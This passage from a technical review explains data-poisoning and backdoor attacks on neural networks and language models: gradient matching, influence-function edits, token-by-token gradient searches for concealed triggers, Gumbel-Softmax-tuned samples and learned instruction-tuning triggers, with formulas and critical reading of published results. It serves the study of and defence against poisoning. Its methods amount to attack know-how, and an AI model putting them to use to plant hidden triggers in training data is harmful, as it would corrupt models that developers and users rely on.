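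For plain gradient descent, this reversal is only approximate, because the algorithm computes the gradient at the later parameters. In the example with $x = 1$, going back from $\theta = 0.1$ gives 0.01 instead of 0. The error shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to raise the victim's overall error rate, and their attack worked against small models. They trained spam filters on 100 emails and added up to 20 poisoned ones. When the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the data, the error rate rose to as much as 30 per cent for two linear classifiers and 25 per cent for a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. With 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, poisoned samples making up less than 6 per cent of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier.

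The attack was much weaker against a deeper network. Adding ten poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones raised the error of a convolutional image network with more than 450,000 parameters slightly, but not significantly. In the same set-up, the error of logistic regression rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent, while random label changes raised it only to 2.1 per cent. Poisoned digits made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

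Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resistant to small amounts of poison. The attacker's gradient may also have been poor, because they cut the simulated training short and optimised one poisoned sample at a time. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The test was also small, with three digit classes and five splits of the data. And it is hard to raise a network's error on all inputs by controlling only 1 per cent of the training set.

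### Matching gradients

A first-order expansion of the one-step formula leads to a cheaper method:

$$L_{adv}(\theta') \approx L_{adv}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta)$$

For a given learning rate and gradient lengths, the attacker gains most when the poisoned sample's gradient points in the same direction as $\nabla_\theta L_{adv}$, the gradient of the attacker's loss. In targeted poisoning, $\nabla_\theta L_{adv}$ is the gradient that the target input would produce if the attacker could put it in the training set with the wrong label. The attacker usually can't do that, but can make permitted samples whose gradients point in the same direction.

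Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this into an attack on image classifiers. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one sample, $x_{adv}$ the target image and $y_{adv}$ the label the attacker wants for it. The attacker changes $P$ training images $x_i$ by small amounts $\Delta_i$ to minimise

$$B(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{adv}, y_{adv};\theta) \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i;\theta)}{\left\|\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{adv}, y_{adv};\theta)\right\|\ \left\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i;\theta)\right\|}$$

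The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues compare directions because the lengths of gradients vary so much during training that no fixed set of images could match them throughout. For small, thin networks, however, they found that matching length as well as direction sometimes gave a stronger attack. The chosen training images already belong to class $y_{adv}$, so their labels still look correct after small pixel changes.

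Changing $\Delta_i$ to lower $B$ still requires the mixed second derivative, because it means differentiating a training gradient with respect to a sample. But the calculation needs only the poisoned samples, the target and one fixed set of parameters from a trained clean model. Making the poisoned images takes about as long as one epoch (one pass through the training data). MetaPoison, an earlier attack from 2020, unrolled two training steps across 24 surrogate models, which Geiping and colleagues estimate took about 8,900 epochs.

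The saving depends on the strong assumption that gradients aligned at the attacker's $\theta$ stay aligned during the victim's training, which starts from a different $\theta$ and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment stays above some positive margin and the steps are small enough, each step lowers $L_{adv}$, and the gradient of $L_{adv}$ tends to zero. The attack does not guarantee that the alignment will last throughout training. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, they found that the average cosine between the gradients stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but became negative after an early phase on clean data. This supports the explanation for that network.

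The assumption fails in the one-parameter example. At $\theta = 0$, any positive $x$ gives perfect alignment, so $B$ is the same for $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. But with $x = 2$, the training gradient is zero at $\theta = 0.5$ and points the wrong way for larger $\theta$.

On images, gradient matching worked much better than earlier attacks. The first tests poisoned 1 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Against ResNet-18 models trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for MetaPoison. These rates come from ten random targets, with eight newly trained victim models for each target.

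The attack's success depended on details of the victim's training. Many victims randomly shift, crop and flip images during training. In one comparison, every attack succeeded when the victim made no such changes, but only 32.5 per cent succeeded when the victim made them and the attacker had not allowed for them. Success rose to 91 per cent when the attacker applied the same random changes while optimising the poison and differentiated through them.

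Changing the architecture could also weaken the attack. In a benchmark with smaller pixel changes and 100 trials, poisoned images made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the same architecture and 8 per cent against VGG11. Using a mixture of architectures as surrogates raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35 per cent.

The method needs little enough computation that Geiping and colleagues could use it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures. They changed 0.05 per cent of the images, altering each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded against newly trained ResNet-18 models 80 per cent of the time. Making the poisoned images took under four GPU hours, and they estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days.

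These 2020 results show that training a deep image network from scratch does not protect it from poisoning. They don't directly contradict the weak 2017 result, because the attacker's aim had changed. Moving one chosen image across a decision boundary is much easier than raising a network's error rate on all inputs. On text, the attacker would also have to replace whole tokens instead of making the small changes $\Delta_i$.

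### Influence functions and edited training data

Influence functions skip the path of training and consider only its end point. If training reaches a minimum, the training gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{train}(x;\theta^{*}) = 0$$

This has to remain true when $x$ changes, so $\theta^{*}$ must move to compensate. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$M + H\,\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}M$$

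$$\nabla_x L_{adv}(\theta^{*}) = -M^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{adv}(\theta^{*})$$

This technique, implicit differentiation, gives the one-step formula evaluated at the end of training, with the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate. If $H$ stays constant and training converges, $H^{-1}$ is also the sum of the factors $\eta(I-\eta H)^k$ from infinitely many reversed steps. In the one-parameter example at $x = 2$, $\theta^{*}$ is 0.5, $H$ is 4, $M$ is 1 and the slope of $L_{adv}$ is −0.5, so the gradient is +0.125. This has the correct sign for full training, unlike the one-step estimate.

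The formula assumes that the victim reaches a minimum, that $H$ is invertible there and that the change in $x$ is small. For a model with $p$ parameters, inverting $H$ takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. The Hessian of the 450,000-parameter digit network alone would fill about 810 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. An attacker can instead solve $Hv = \nabla_\theta L_{adv}$ step by step without forming $H$. Muñoz-González and colleagues object that this still requires training to reach the minimum precisely, which is rarely practical for deep networks.

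More recent work uses rougher approximations that scale to larger models. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with smaller matrices that are easy to invert. They also add a small constant to the curvature, which keeps the inverse stable. Their attacker edits existing training samples instead of adding new ones. Following a derivation by Koh and Liang from 2017, they treat an edit $\delta$ to sample $z$ as a transfer of weight from $z$ to $z + \delta$. With $n$ training samples, and with $M$ now computed from the loss on $z$ alone, the parameters change by

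$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}M\delta$$

The attack first ranks the training samples by influence, the estimated effect of giving each one slightly more weight. It edits the 100 samples with the most negative scores, each in the direction that should most increase the target behaviour, and then resumes training from a late checkpoint. (By the paper's formula, a negative score means that more weight on the sample would lower the measured loss, but its text says the reverse.)

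On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 images and tried all ten classes as targets for each of 200 test images. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of experiments in which the network predicted the target class rose from 10 to 37 per cent. In the initial 10 per cent, the target was the class the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack switched the prediction to the target class in 547, or about 30 per cent. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Inserting 100 mislabelled copies of the test image worked better than the edits.

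The network in these experiments trained on clean data for nine epochs and on the edited images only in the tenth. When the researchers introduced the edited images earlier, or at the extreme trained on them from scratch, the effect generally shrank. This fits the assumptions of the method, which computes the edits from one set of trained parameters. Its approximation becomes less reliable as the parameters move away from those values.

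For language, they used a transformer with about 8 million parameters trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps to try to make the model predict one animal where another belonged, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The probability of the target animal rose significantly more than the probabilities of eight other animals, but it exceeded that of the correct animal at only 0.1 per cent of positions on average.

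Rosser and colleagues attribute this weakness to the larger model, the smaller share of edited data, poorer influence estimates and the need to choose whole tokens, but the experiment changed all four at once. An earlier test suggests that discrete tokens are not the only problem. In that test, a small transformer learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places, and the attacker could alter the token vectors freely, which a real attacker couldn't do. The edits still had little effect on what the model had learned with confidence. In one example, the wrong shift gained 2.24 in log-probability relative to the correct one, but the model still strongly preferred the correct shift.

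Rosser and colleagues report testing Infusion with longer training only on CIFAR-10, although Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, describe its effects as fading with longer training on transformers and language models. The effect on language models was already weak after 1,000 steps, and Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that current attacks would survive full pre-training or later fine-tuning.

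The influence estimates are one likely weak point. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC and another method, TRAK, often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned samples responsible. Luo and colleagues tested the estimates' predictions directly on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning samples by their estimated influence on abstention, meaning how readily a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. If the estimates were right, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring samples or deleting the lowest-scoring ones should have increased abstention. Neither did so reliably, and in some models abstention fell.

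The same samples had a much larger effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Rewriting the answers to decline increased abstention, rewriting them to comply reduced it, and both had more effect than rewriting randomly chosen samples. An attacker might therefore use influence scores to choose which samples to alter, even if the scores can't predict the effect of reweighting those samples. But the rewritten answers openly demonstrate the desired behaviour, so this result doesn't show that the subtle edits Infusion is meant to produce would work on models of this size.

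## Searching for poisoned text token by token

An attacker can follow the gradient directly when changing pixels, but not when changing text. The gradient with respect to a token is a direction in embedding space, the space of vectors that the model uses to represent tokens. A small step in that direction leads to a vector that matches no token, so the attacker can't write it into a review or a web page.

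Rounding to the nearest token seldom helps because, after a small step, the nearest token is usually the original one. A step long enough to reach another token may leave the region where the gradient is accurate. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the gradient to rank actual tokens, a technique they adapted from work on adversarial examples.

### Ranking the vocabulary

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$ of the poisoned sample, and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $e_i$, which the attacker gets from the one-step approximation. To first order, the replacement changes the attacker's loss by

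$$(e_v - e_i)^{\top} g_i$$

The term with $e_i$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by the dot product $e_v^{\top} g_i$. The candidate with the lowest score is predicted to reduce $L_{adv}$ the most. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every position in a 20-token sample takes 768 million multiplications if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each embedding has 768 entries. A graphics processor does this in a fraction of a second.

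Evaluating the loss itself takes much more computation, because for each candidate the attacker has to repeat the simulated training step and then run the updated model on $D_{adv}$. With 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, there are 1,000,000 possible single replacements. Wallace and colleagues compute the loss only for the 50 tokens with the lowest scores at each position, which leaves 1,000 candidates in this example. They make the replacement with the lowest loss, then compute new gradients and search again.

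The attacker needs this second check because embeddings of different tokens can be far apart, and the linear estimate is reliable only for small changes. The one-parameter example from the previous section shows how badly the estimate can fail. Suppose the sample is a single token with value $x = 1$, and the attacker can replace it with a token whose value is −1, 0.5, 2 or 25. One training step gives $\theta' = 0.1x$, so the true loss after that step is $(0.1x - 1)^2/2$. At $x = 1$, this loss is 0.405 and its gradient is −0.09.

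| Candidate | Score | Predicted loss | True loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.585 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 | −0.045 | 0.450 | 0.451 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| 25 | −2.25 | −1.755 | 1.125 |

The predictions are good for the three nearby candidates. The token with the value 25 has by far the best score, but its predicted loss is negative, which is impossible for a squared error, and its true loss is almost three times the current one. Picking it based on its score would make the attack worse. The attacker can avoid this mistake by computing the true loss for each token on the shortlist, which leads to picking the token with the value 2.

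However, the check is exact only for one training step. Over a full training run, $x = 2$ is still a worse choice than $x = 1$. Rechecking the shortlist corrects the error of the linear estimate, but not the error of treating the victim's whole training as a single step.

Measurements on a real network also suggest that the linear estimate can be very inaccurate for whole words. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, replaced words in film reviews and compared the predicted and actual changes in an LSTM's loss. They measured the training loss on the edited text, with no simulated training step. In a randomly initialised LSTM, one replacement lowered the loss by 0.0098, against a predicted 0.0004. In a trained LSTM, two replacements lowered it by 0.37 and 0.42, against predictions of 0.0012 and 0.038. All three predictions had the right sign but were too small, by factors of 11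 to about 300. Because the errors vary so much, the estimate may well not rank the best token first.

### Leaving out the trigger

In Dai and Chen's attack, every poisoned review contains the trigger sentence, so a victim who learns the trigger can find all of them with a text search. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues required that their poisoned samples share no tokens with the trigger phrase. Because the tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, the rule also excludes pieces of the phrase's words.

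To make a film title a trigger for positive sentiment without including it in the poisoned text, the attacker starts with a negative sentence that contains the title and labels it positive. This would already be an effective poisoned sample. The attacker then replaces one token at a time until no token of the title is left, using the gradient to help find substitutes that preserve as much of the sample's effect on training as possible. In the samples that Wallace and colleagues print, most of the original sentence remains, with a string of unrelated words in place of the title.

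These samples conceal only which phrase the attacker has chosen. They are not clean-label samples, because a sentence that still calls something a waste of time has a positive label. A careful reader would notice both the label and the broken grammar.

The search averages gradients over several batches and surrogate models, so it favours tokens that help the attack under many training conditions. Wallace and colleagues also started each poisoned sample from a different sentence. Using several samples strengthens the attack and makes it harder for the victim to remove all of them.

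Feature collision may partly explain why a model learns about a phrase that its training data do not contain. In a feature collision, the search finds text that the model represents almost exactly as it represents sentences with the trigger. Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation by plotting RoBERTa's representations of 10 poisoned samples, 20 test sentences with the film title and 700 ordinary training samples. In a model trained without the poison, many of the poisoned samples lay further from the test sentences than ordinary samples did. After training on the poison, some of them moved close to the test sentences. Similarity in the clean model is therefore not the only reason the attack works, but a two-dimensional plot of ten poisoned samples can't show the other reasons.

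### Three experiments, with and without the phrase

Wallace and colleagues tested the concealed attack on three tasks. For comparison, they ran a plain attack, which adds the starting sentences to the training set with the phrase still in them.

The sentiment experiment used three triggers: "James Bond: No Time to Die", "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor". The last is a hard case because the phrase is an insult and the attacker wants it to signal praise. The researchers wrote 50 negative sentences around each phrase as $D_{adv}$. With 50 poisoned samples, the plain attack succeeded every time for all three phrases. The concealed attack's success varied between phrases and reached only 49 per cent for the film title.

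The 50 poisoned samples made up 0.07 per cent of the training set, but most of that set consists of fragments cut from longer sentences. Without the fragments, 6,920 clean samples remain, and the 50 make up 0.7 per cent.

In the language-modelling experiment, the attacker wanted the model to write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". The victim fine-tuned a transformer, pretrained on Wikipedia articles, on about 50,000 Reddit comments. $D_{adv}$ contained 100 hostile statements about the phone, and $L_{adv}$ measured the model's error in predicting the words of each statement, excluding the phrase itself. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations of "Apple iPhone" and judged each one by hand. With 150 concealed samples, nearly 20 per cent were negative. Even without concealment, the attack had little effect with fewer than 50 samples, so controlling generated text was harder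 than changing a classifier's label.

In one of the printed samples, the search replaced "Apple iPhone" with the names of another technology company and device. A model trained on such samples might become more negative about gadgets in general, including the iPhone. Counting negative continuations for other brands would show how specific the effect is to the iPhone.

For translation, the victim trained a German-English transformer from scratch on 160,239 sentence pairs. The attacker wanted the German for "iced coffee" to be translated as "hot coffee", and the German for "beef burger" as "fish burger". Each poisoned sample was a pair of sentences, so the search changed the English sentence first and then the German one. Wallace and colleagues relaxed the rule against overlap for this task. The poisoned samples could contain "coffee" and "burger", but not the words the attacker wanted to mistranslate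 or their wrong translations. The loss $L_{adv}$ included only the words of the desired wrong phrase.

The test for each attack used 36 new sentences and counted only the exact wrong phrase as a success. For the coffee trigger, the plain attack succeeded every time with more than 30 samples. The concealed attack needed more than 50 samples to have any effect. With 150, some of them repeated copies, its success rate passed 40 per cent, or about 15 mistranslations.

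| Task and trigger | Plain attack | Concealed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film title | 100% with 50 samples | 49% with 50 samples |
| Language model, "Apple iPhone" | negative text appears from about 50 samples | nearly 20% with 150 samples |
| Translation, "iced coffee" | 100% with more than 30 samples | over 40% with 150 samples |

The gradient search thus makes the poison harder to trace but considerably weaker. An attacker willing to leave the phrase in the training data does better without gradients. The results also don't show how much the gradient contributes, because Wallace and colleagues compare the concealed attack only with the plain one and with an unpoisoned model. It would be useful to also test samples with random words in place of the phrase, since a negative sentence with a positive label may have some effect whatever those words are.

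Concealment also weakens attacks on newer models. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) repeated the comparison with 50 samples and found that concealment reduced the attack's success rate from 97 to 53 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B and from 97 to 73 per cent on RoBERTa.

### Tuning a distribution over tokens

The search above changes one token at a time. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts every position of a sample at once by replacing each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary.

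At position $i$ the attacker keeps an adjustable number $\Psi_{i,v}$ for each token $v$. The weights come from a softmax with added noise:

$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\left((\Psi_{i,v} + G_{i,v})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{u}\exp\left((\Psi_{i,u} + G_{i,u})/\tau\right)}$$

The $G_{i,v}$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights spread. This method is called the Gumbel-Softmax. The model receives the weighted average $\sum_v \pi_{i,v}e_v$ instead of one token's embedding. This average changes smoothly with $\Psi$, so the attacker can tune $\Psi$ by ordinary gradient descent and then draw actual tokens from the tuned distribution.

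Without the noise, the optimisation might settle on an average that isn't close to any token. In the one-parameter example, the best value for one training step is $x = 10$, which gives a loss of zero. No candidate has this value, but an average with a weight of 8/23 on 25 and 15/23 on 2 does. If the attacker drew a token with these probabilities, it would be 25 about a third of the time, with a loss of 1.125, and otherwise 2, with a loss of 0.32. The Gumbel noise reduces this problem. Taking the token with the largest noisy number is the same as drawing a token from the distribution, and at a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on that token, so the attacker optimises over inputs that already resemble real tokens.

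Bouaziz and colleagues combined this with gradient matching. They wanted a language model to learn a secret that consists of a prompt $x^{(s)}$ and a response $y^{(s)}$, both made of randomly chosen tokens. The secret never appears in the training data. They computed the gradient that it would produce in a pretrained surrogate model, and tuned each poisoned sample $x^{(p)}$ to raise the cosine similarity

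$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^{(p)})\right)$$

To trace the use of a dataset, its owner adds such samples before publishing it. Later the owner gives the secret prompt to a suspect model and checks whether the secret response appears among the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens. If the model never saw the dataset, a random token is among these with probability $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The owner can therefore calculate exactly how likely a given number of matches is by chance.

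Bouaziz and colleagues tested the attack on transformers with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each victim model from a new random initialisation on 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest. The main comparison used a 360-million-parameter model and four secrets, each with a one-token response. Poisoned samples made up 0.003 per cent of the training tokens, or about 150,000 tokens. The probability of getting such results by chance was as low as $10^{-14}$. In a further test with one secret, the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on common benchmarks.

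Two baselines serve as comparisons for the tuned samples. The first scatters single tokens of the secret prompt and response through random text, so that the model can learn which tokens go together. It reached a chance probability of $10^{-4}$ at best, so the tuned samples must do more than teach such pairings. The second, a canary, inserts the secret itself into the training data. It worked better than the tuned samples, just as Wallace and colleagues' plain attack worked better than their concealed one. But a developer can block a canary by preventing the model from repeating its training data word for word.

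The tiny probabilities can make the attack look stronger than it was. For a victim with 135 million parameters, Bouaziz and colleagues report chance probabilities of $8.13 \times 10^{-4}$, $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3.37 \times 10^{-11}$ for samples tuned on surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters respectively. If the ten most likely tokens count as guesses from a vocabulary of 49,136, these are the probabilities of getting at least one, two and three of the four secrets right by luck. The samples had thus implanted one, two and three secrets respectively. They conclude that samples from larger models are more effective, but four secrets are few for such a comparison.

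The most extreme result, about $10^{-55}$, comes from the 1.4-billion-parameter model with four responses of five tokens each. A value of this size would result if 17 of the 20 response tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices. This gives the owner strong evidence that the model trained on the marked dataset. An attacker who needs the model to write a particular sentence would require more, because the model would have to choose every token in it.

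The method assumes that the owner knows the victim's tokenizer and architecture. The experiments tested transfer only between model sizes, because the surrogates and victims came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. Another tokenizer would split the same text into different tokens, so the victim would train on a different sequence from the one the owner tuned. Bouaziz and colleagues say that transfer to other tokenizers is not guaranteed. The owner also has to pretrain a surrogate model, which takes a lot of compute. The objective doesn't reward readable text, so the samples look like random strings of words, which simple filters can catch.

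### Training a model to write the samples

Readable samples are easier to get from a language model than from a token search. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that a target model trained on the paraphrases acquired a chosen property. They present this as a way to control synthetic training data, for good or bad ends.

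They use the gradient to reward the generator. Let $w_j$ be the weight of paraphrase $j$ in the target's training loss, normally 1, and $\Phi$ a measure of the property they want. The reward for the paraphrase is

$$r_j = \left.\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_j}\right|_{w=1}$$

after the target has trained on all the paraphrases. A high reward means that giving the text slightly more weight would bring the target closer to the goal. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write such texts. The reward applies to a whole text, so the method needs no derivative with respect to individual tokens, and the problem of landing between words does not arise.

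Thrush and colleagues also tested how much it matters to follow the target's training for more than one step. In one experiment, they tried to draw the number 67 in a 6-by-7 patch of GPT-2's weights, with the sign of each weight's change as a pixel. They computed rewards through 1, 8 or 96 training steps, then checked each result by training a fresh GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only a generator trained with 96-step rewards produced a perfect picture, and it took a second attempt with different articles. More steps generally gave steadier results, but the number of steps correlated only weakly with performance.

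The optimiser mattered more, because the generator failed when the reward calculation used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients. This happened even if the target later trained with Adam. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward reduces to the dot product of the training gradient and the gradient of the goal, which gradient matching normalises into a cosine. Wallace and colleagues' one-step formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Poisoned samples might therefore work better if the attacker modelled the victim's actual optimiser. The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary attack, because a wrong label is easier to produce than a precise pattern in the weights.

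The results are limited as evidence about poisoning because the generator wrote all of the target's training texts, whereas a poisoner usually controls a tiny share.

### Word replacement on recurrent networks

All these attacks targeted transformers. No published work appears to test no-overlap trigger poisoning, or samples tuned with the Gumbel-Softmax, on a recurrent network. The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who used gradient scores to choose word replacements on an LSTM and then trained new LSTMs on the edited text. Their attack has no trigger. It was meant to let people make their own posts "unlearnable", by editing them so that a model trained on them would learn nothing useful. *TextCloak* (2026), a later work with the same aim, gives essentially the same scoring formula when it describes the classic approach.

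Li and colleagues changed one word in each training text, choosing the replacement that would lower the training loss most. This can harm training because a word that makes the label trivial to predict brings the loss almost to zero, so the model gets hardly any gradient from the rest of the text. They ranked every combination of position and replacement and took the best-scoring one that met their constraints, without the second check that Wallace and colleagues use.

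When LSTMs with about 3.8 million parameters were trained on the edited texts to classify film reviews and news articles, they did poorly on clean test data. The edits also worked on BiDAF, a question-answering model that combines LSTMs with attention. For both classification tasks, the most effective replacements came from an untrained LSTM with random parameters.

Li and colleagues found that none of these replacement words appeared in more than one class, and that in the news data five words accounted for at least 91 per cent of the replacements in each class. The gradient search had in effect done what Dai and Chen did by hand, putting the same words into many texts with the same label. Li and colleagues then dropped the gradients and inserted one fixed symbol per class. This made the text unlearnable for BERT too, wherever they put the symbol.

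The LSTM edits tended to fall near the end of the text. This fits the way gradients shrink as they pass back through a recurrent network, because a ranking across all positions favours those with large gradients. The position also depends on the task, since all the BiDAF edits were within one word of the answer. Shrinking gradients would affect Wallace and colleagues' procedure less, because it makes a separate shortlist for each position, and shrinking the gradient by a constant factor does not change the order within a list. Candidates for early positions would therefore still reach the second check, where they could be chosen only if they had a real effect on the model after the training step.

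Editing a small share of the training texts in this way probably would not harm a model much. When Li and colleagues added the symbols to 80 to 95 per cent of the film reviews and left the others clean, BERT was no less accurate than when it trained on the clean reviews alone. It learned from the clean reviews and gained little or nothing from the rest. The LSTM results show that gradient-scored replacements can control what a recurrent network learns when every training text contains one. Planting a backdoor with 50 samples among tens of thousands is much harder, and nobody seems to have tried it on an LSTM with samples that omit the trigger.

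## How poisoned samples relate to adversarial examples

An attacker can make both adversarial examples and poisoned samples by adjusting an input $x$ to lower a loss, but the loss depends on $x$ in different ways:

$$\text{adversarial example:}\quad \min_{x}\ L_{adv}(x;\theta)$$

$$\text{poisoned sample:}\quad \min_{x}\ L_{adv}(D_{adv};\theta^{*}(x))$$

For an adversarial example, the parameters are fixed, and the attacker gets the gradient by continuing ordinary backpropagation to the input. A poisoned sample $x$ affects the attacker's loss only through the parameters, so the gradient has to pass through at least one training step.

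An input can be useless as an adversarial example and still work as a poisoned sample. In the one-parameter model from the earlier sections, whose output is $\theta x$, the output at $\theta = 0$ is zero for every $x$. Changing the input therefore can't alter the output, and the gradient for an adversarial example is zero. The poisoning gradient at the same point was −0.09, because training on a different $x$ would change $\theta$.

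### Adversarial sequences for a recurrent network

Early methods for making adversarial examples were designed for networks without loops. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted them by unfolding the network over time, as backpropagation through time does. They then differentiated the outputs with respect to the inputs, with the parameters held fixed. The result is the forward derivative, a matrix with one entry for each pair of input step $i$ and output step $j$:

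$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y^{(j)}}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

In a simple recurrent network, these derivatives can vanish over long distances, just as training gradients do. The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked largely avoids this problem because it classifies each review using the average of the LSTM's outputs over all words, which gives every word a short path to the classifier's output.

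To change the classifier's decision, the attacker picks a word in the review and looks for a replacement in a dictionary $D$ of 10,000 words. If the word has the embedding $e_i$ and the classifier currently chooses class $y$, the replacement is

$$\arg\min_{z \in D}\ \left\|\,\mathrm{sgn}(e_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J[i,y])\,\right\|$$

Each embedding has 128 entries. For each entry, the replacement word's value should be higher or lower than the original's, whichever makes the current class less likely. The attacker keeps replacing words this way until the classifier's decision changes.

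This rule uses only the signs of the derivatives, so an entry that strongly affects the decision counts no more than one that barely affects it. This makes the rule cruder than the dot product that Wallace and colleagues later used for their shortlist.

The attack still changed the classifier's decision on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71 words, or about 13 per cent. But the classifier had overfitted, since it was right on every training review and on only 78 per cent of test reviews. Papernot and colleagues give no figure for attacks on test reviews and don't compare the rule with random replacements.

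They also did not check whether people would still read the altered reviews the same way. In their example, the attack replaces the first word of a one-sentence negative review with "Excellent", and the review remains obviously negative. Nine such replacements in a longer review could leave a reader unsure whether it is positive or negative.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a small recurrent network that outputs a sequence of numbers. To change one output step, they altered input steps where that output's derivative was large and the other outputs' derivatives were small. In their example, altering one value at each of two input steps changed the two chosen outputs. They report no measurements beyond this example.

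### Universal triggers and backdoors

An attacker usually makes an adversarial example for a single input, but a universal trigger is a phrase, found by search, that makes an unpoisoned model err on most inputs the attacker adds it to. In use, it looks just like a backdoor, since in both cases the attacker adds a phrase and the model gives the wrong output. However, a universal trigger exploits a weakness the model already has, so the attacker has to accept whatever phrase the search finds. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the phrase and uses poisoned samples to create the weakness. One can tell the two apart by trying the phrase on a model trained without the poison.

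An attacker can also combine them. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, first searched for a trigger $\delta$ that pushes a language model towards a target response $y_T$ on many queries $x_i$ at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(f_\theta(I, x_i + \delta),\ y_T\right)$$

$I$ is the instruction, and $x_i + \delta$ is the query with the trigger appended. The formula contains no training step, so this is the adversarial-example problem with one change shared by $N$ inputs. The search uses gradients to shortlist tokens, tests a random subset of them on the model and keeps the best. Qiang and colleagues then put the trigger into 40 of 4,000 training samples (1 per cent) and fine-tuned the model for two epochs.

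For comparison, they poisoned the same number of samples with the meaningless trigger "cf". The table shows how many negative film reviews each model still classified correctly when the trigger was present, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Model | No attack | "cf" | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5-3b | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
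| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

Searching for a trigger did not change whether the attack worked on the LLaMA2 models, and the arbitrary trigger, "cf", did better on the smaller one. On the Flan-T5 models, "cf" failed completely, while the learned trigger succeeded. Whether 40 samples are enough can therefore depend on the trigger.

The results don't show why. The learned trigger may exploit an existing weakness, or it may be easier to learn from a few samples. Testing the trigger on the unpoisoned models would help separate these explanations, but Qiang and colleagues report no such test. In a second task, sorting requests by topic, the learned trigger was "messages" and the target answer was "email". The trigger may well have pushed the model towards that answer before any poisoning.

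Qiang and colleagues say they choose the poisoned samples at random and leave the labels unchanged. If both are true, the trigger appears with positive and negative labels, so the model wouldn't learn to link it to the target label. They probably chose samples that already had the target label, but they don't say so.

Their summary measure, the relative drop in accuracy, can also be misleading. If a trigger made Flan-T5-11b call every review positive, accuracy would fall by 48.5 per cent. The reported drop is larger, at 54.6 per cent, because the trigger also reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 98.0 to 80.6 per cent, which does not help an attacker who wants positive labels.

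### Adversarial examples as training data

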